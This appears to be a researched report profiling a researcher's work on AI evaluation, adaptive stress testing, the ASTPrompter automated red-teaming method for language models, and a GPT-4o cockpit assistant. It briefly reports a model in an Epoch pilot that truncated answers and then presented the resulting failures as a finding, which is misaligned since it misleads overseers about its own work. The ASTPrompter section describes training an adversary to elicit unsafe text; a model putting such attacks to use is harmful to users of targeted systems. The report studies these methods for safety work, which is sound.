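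### Evaluation in real use since 2024

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) came to similar conclusions in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* by looking at industries such as cars and medicines. Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both papers, so this is not fully independent support. Weidinger and colleagues want tests that reflect real use, metrics that improve with experience, and institutions to fund and enforce testing. They cite a review which found that less than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the technology.

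They also suggest monitoring a model after release, which partly addresses the worry that nobody can predict how people will use it. In the United States, a database of reported vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Similarly, an AI company might discover that users misunderstand working code written by its model, and then start testing whether the model's code is easy to read.

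The research organisation Epoch AI has since used its own work to build the kind of test that many of the interviewees wanted. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and research planning by the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model, so readers can interpret a model's score without comparing it with other models' scores.

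The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None met the standard for employees. This is good evidence that the top-ranked model can still be inadequate for a particular job, but it comes from one organisation, and the choice of tasks makes failure more likely. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates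 that step in its daily work.

A combined score can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index, Epoch's Jaeho Lee noted in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it still trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Someone choosing a coding assistant would have done better to look at the software score or, as the interviewees advised, try both models on their own code.

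## What has she done on red-teaming and on language models in aviation?

Hardy's main work on red-teaming is ASTPrompter, a method for finding likely text that leads a language model to write something unsafe. She and Houjun Liu developed it with Bernard Lange and Mykel Kochenderfer, posted a first version in July 2024, and revised it in September 2025. It adapts a technique that engineers had used on aircraft and cars. Hardy has also worked on aviation directly, mostly on an assistant that advises pilots in emergencies.

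### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain why their method looks for the most likely failures and not just any failure. It is easy to make a car crash in a simulator, for example by having an oncoming driver swerve into its lane too late for any driving software to avoid the collision.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) starts with a simulator that contains both the system and its surroundings. The tester has to define three things:

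- The state: where everything is at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian.
- The disturbances: chance events such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading. Each has a probability that can depend on the state.
- The failures: the states that count as failing, such as a collision.

A search algorithm then chooses the disturbances, one time step after another. This is a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the current choice. If x₀ is the first disturbance and s₀ the first state, the algorithm tries to maximise

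p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

over all the runs that end in a failure. It learns by trial and error from a reward with three parts. At each step it gets the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is lower for rarer events. If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed bonus. If not, it gets a penalty for how far the run was from failing, which tells it whether it is getting closer.

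Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances that each have a 10% chance, and another needs a single disturbance with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The first crash has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a log of −6.9, while the second has a log of −9.2. The algorithm ranks the first higher, even though more things have to go wrong. The bonus must be large enough, or the algorithm would return likely runs in which nothing fails.

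*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tried this on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It found collisions by exploiting a flaw in the driving software, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. For the demonstration, the team chose software they knew was unsafe, so the experiment shows that the method can find a known weakness.

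The tests of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that grew out of Kochenderfer's earlier work, were more serious. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues got prototypes from the US aviation regulator, searched for likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft, and reported the results to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor to find encounters in which only the new system failed.

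Companies have paid for this kind of work through the Stanford Center for AI Safety, where Hardy now manages industry partnerships. GE funded *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which looked for errors in the software that predicts an aircraft's path. In one failure, a curved part of the path ran about three nautical miles past where it should have ended.

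AST cannot prove that a system is safe. Formal verification, which Hardy worked on when she first joined SISL, can, but it has trouble with large and complex systems. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that, in practice, AST also tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly.

### How ASTPrompter works

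In ASTPrompter, the state is the conversation so far. One language model, the adversary, writes a line of text, and a second model, the defender, continues it. The defender is the system under test and does not change. A conversation starts from a harmless Reddit post, lasts three turns, and counts as a failure if Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, rates the text as unsafe.

The method also needs to know how likely the adversary's text is, and for this it uses perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a text of n tokens,

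Perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

Text has low perplexity when the model assigns it a high probability. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

Two parts of ASTPrompter's reward measure how unsafe the text is, and a third penalizes unlikely text, meaning text with high perplexity. The team can adjust the weight given to likelihood. Lowering it makes the adversary more successful but its text less likely.

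Hardy and Liu's team gives two main reasons to care about likely failures. First, likely text can come up in harmless use, whereas a normal user will probably never type an unlikely string of characters that may break a model. Second, likely failures are better examples of what not to write when developers train a model to be safer, because they are closer to what the model would produce anyway.

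The weak point in this argument is the source of the probabilities. In the crosswalk test they came from a model of how pedestrians move, but in ASTPrompter they come from the defender itself, so they measure how likely a text is under the defender, not necessarily how likely users are to type it. In the team's own data, attacks written by people had higher perplexity than text from an ordinary language model. Low perplexity is therefore decent evidence that a model could fail on its own, but weaker evidence that a person would cause the failure.

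### Results

The main test used Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, as the defender. The team compared ASTPrompter with four other sources of text:

- An adversary fine-tuned on an existing dataset of prompts (supervised fine-tuning).
- AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack method.
- BAD, a collection of attacks that people wrote against chatbots.
- An adversary with no extra training.

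| Source of the adversary's text | Defender's replies rated unsafe | Whole exchanges rated unsafe | Average log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 57.1% | 3.667 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.4% | 19.0% | 3.527 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 13.0% | 4.415 |
| BAD | 3.0% | 2.7% | 4.275 |
| No extra training | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.067 |

The abstract reports an attack success rate 5.1 times higher, with inputs 2.1 times more likely. No single competitor gives both figures, so they appear to come from different baselines. ASTPrompter's success rate was 5.3 times that of supervised fine-tuning (39.0 ÷ 7.4), which is close to the abstract's figure, but supervised fine-tuning produced slightly more likely text. The 2.1 figure matches the comparison with AdvPrompter (exp(4.415 − 3.667) ≈ 2.1), but there ASTPrompter's success rate was 6.8 times as high.

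The 2.1 is also a ratio per token, so over ten tokens it would compound to a factor of more than 1,000. The team concludes that its attack causes "almost no change to perplexity" compared with normal text. That looks too generous, because the gap of 0.6 in the logarithm means that perplexity was about 1.8 times as high.

The team then tried adversaries on defenders from other model families. An adversary built from Mistral-7B got average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 (out of 1) against all four defenders. One built from Llama got between 0.20 and 0.24, and one from the much smaller TinyLlama got 0.06 or 0.07. The team suspects that Mistral scored so high because its developers had not filtered unsafe material from its original training data. The scores depended almost entirely on the adversary and hardly at all on the defender. That makes adversaries easier to reuse, but it's a problem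 for a stress test, which developers use to learn about the system they are testing.

The adversaries also kept returning to a few themes, mainly politics, sex and profanity. Corso and colleagues had found the same repetition in tests of self-driving cars. A developer who wants to find many kinds of failure in a model would need a way to push the search toward new ones.

### Use in safety training

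To see whether the failures are useful, the team trained GPT-2, an old model with no safety measures, to avoid text like the adversary's. They then compared this "hardened" version with the original on two sets of attacks.

| Attacks | GPT-2's own unsafety, before and after | Whole exchange, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From existing prompts | 0.082 → 0.046 (−44%) | 0.239 → 0.204 (−15%) |
| From the TinyLlama adversary | 0.160 → 0.076 (−53%) | 0.494 → 0.436 (−12%) |

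The unsafety of GPT-2's own lines fell by roughly half, but that of the whole exchange fell by only 12–15%. The smaller drop is partly expected, because the exchange includes the adversary's lines, which the training did not change. GPT-2's own score is therefore the fairer measure of whether the training worked. The test measured only unsafety, so it would not have shown whether GPT-2 became worse at writing in general. The team calls the investigation preliminary, which seems right.

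### Limits and possible misuse

All the results on Llama come from one random seed, although BetterBench recommends that benchmark developers use several. The difference between 39.0% and 7.4% is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but smaller differences could be. A second training run might also produce a noticeably better or worse adversary.

Relying on Llama Guard is a bigger concern. It classifies text without information about who is speaking, to whom or why, and the team warns that similar classifiers have shown biases. An adversary trained against a single classifier can also learn to exploit its mistakes, so some of the "unsafe" replies may be harmless. People could check this by reading a sample, as *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) did for a similar method, EvoTox. Human raters confirmed that EvoTox's prompts read naturally, and domain experts found the replies significantly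 more toxic than replies to the original prompts. Those tests covered models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, whereas ASTPrompter's main tests stopped at about 8 billion.

ASTPrompter's defenders had also not gone through safety post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Hardy and Liu's team presents the method as a way for developers to find problems before that stage. But without that training in the tested models, the 39% figure is weak evidence about the chatbots most people use.

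Someone could use the method to produce harmful text or attack a deployed system. The team argues that developers need to know which conditions are riskiest before they release a model, and that they can use the attacks as negative training examples. It also proposes content warnings and instructions for getting the safety classifier, so that users can screen the output. None of this would stop a determined attacker. A better defence of publication is that the attacks worked on small models that had few safeguards.

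Hardy presented ASTPrompter in September 2024 at a workshop on red-teaming procedures at ZEW, a German economic research institute. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists Kochenderfer's project on evaluating language models with AST under a title that describes the testing as unsupervised. Schmidt Sciences announced the first 27 projects of its AI safety programme, worth $10 million in total, in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

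### An assistant for pilots

In August 2024, Hardy gave a talk to NASA's human systems integration group on building a cockpit assistant from a language model. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen et al., 2025) describes such an assistant. Hardy is the sixth of its eight authors, who also include Liu, Jafari, Asmar and Kochenderfer. LeRAAT probably came out of the Airbus project that Hardy led at SISL, since the tool runs on a simulated Airbus A320neo and the paper's acknowledgements include Acubed, Airbus's innovation centre in California.

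LeRAAT connects OpenAI's GPT-4o to the flight simulator X-Plane. Until something happens, it only monitors the aircraft's warnings. A warning, or a pilot pressing a button, sets off the following steps:

1. The software collects the warning messages and flight data, along with the weather and runways at nearby airports.
2. It searches the aircraft's manual for the ten passages most relevant to the situation.
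3. GPT-4o receives all of this and writes its advice.
4. A second request to the language model shortens the advice, and the result appears in a window in the cockpit.

The pilot can then type follow-up questions. Looking up passages before writing an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation. It is meant to reduce hallucination, in which a language model generates plausible but false information.

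The sample output on SISL's *LeRAAT* code page suggests that the problem remained. The aircraft data there show an amber caution about low pressure in one hydraulic pump, and no red warnings. But the long version of the advice mentions a red alert to land as soon as possible, and tells the captain to take over the flying because only the captain's display is available. The data show neither the alert nor a display failure. The short version omits both reasons but still tells the captain to take over and the crew to declare "MAYDAY". If the data and the advice come from the same run, as the page implies, a pilot who read only the short version would lack the details needed to notice the mistake.

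Schlichting and colleagues asked three professional pilots to try LeRAAT in two simulated emergencies. In the first, a flight from Miami to San Francisco had a fuel imbalance. The assistant identified it as a possible leak, then ranked airports for a diversion. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the assistant recommended landing because more systems might fail if the flight continued.

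All three pilots valued the help with choosing an airport, and one who flies the A320 said other systems lacked it. They wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing, and asked for more information about runway directions and official notices to pilots. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the emergency faster than those who didn't, but three pilots provide very weak evidence. Schlichting and colleagues also say that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. Speed only helps if the advice is right, and the study did not measure how often it was. To limit the danger of wrong advice, the team keeps the pilot in charge and restricts the prompts.

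*FlightSense* (2026), which describes a system for predicting flight delays, cites LeRAAT as the precedent for feeding live aviation data to a language model.

A later version of the cockpit assistant was tested in a real aircraft. According to *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026), 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. This comparison makes it a much better test than the first one. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results and had built a new version that speaks, as the first pilots had asked. Beach names Schlichting and Kochenderfer but not Hardy, so it is unclear whether she took part.

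More recent evidence supports the decision to give the model a manual. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit without giving them the aircraft's handbook. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 72.6% of its runs without breaking a safety rule, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. In two thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals but left other required steps undone. Some mistakes came from reasoning that sounds sensible in general but contradicts that aircraft's handbook. A manual might prevent those mistakes, but it would not necessarily stop a model from skipping a step it had completed in another run. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

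### Air traffic near airports

Hardy also co-wrote the 2025 journal version of a paper on simulating aircraft as they approach an airport. The earlier version, *Inferring Traffic Models in Terminal Airspace from Flight Tracks and Procedures* (Jung and Kochenderfer, 2023), explains how the model works. Aircraft are supposed to follow set routes, but weather, pilots and controllers cause them to deviate. The model learns the pattern of these deviations from radar records of arrivals at New York's JFK airport. It can then create artificial flights by adding random deviations to a route.

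Nearby aircraft also react to each other, so Jung and Kochenderfer built a second model that learns from pairs of flights. They generated 1,000 groups of three arrivals with each model and counted how often the distance to the nearest aircraft fell below three miles, the normal horizontal minimum. This happened 781 times when the model treated each aircraft separately and 482 times when it used pairs. The second figure is still far too high to be realistic, and overlapping routes are part of the cause.

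Adaptive stress testing depends on models like this for its probabilities. If simulated aircraft come too close to each other too often, a search for likely collisions will overrate some failures that would almost never happen in real traffic. A tester also can't simply reuse the JFK model elsewhere. When Jung and Kochenderfer applied it to routes into Charlotte, North Carolina, the artificial flights looked more like New York traffic than Charlotte traffic.
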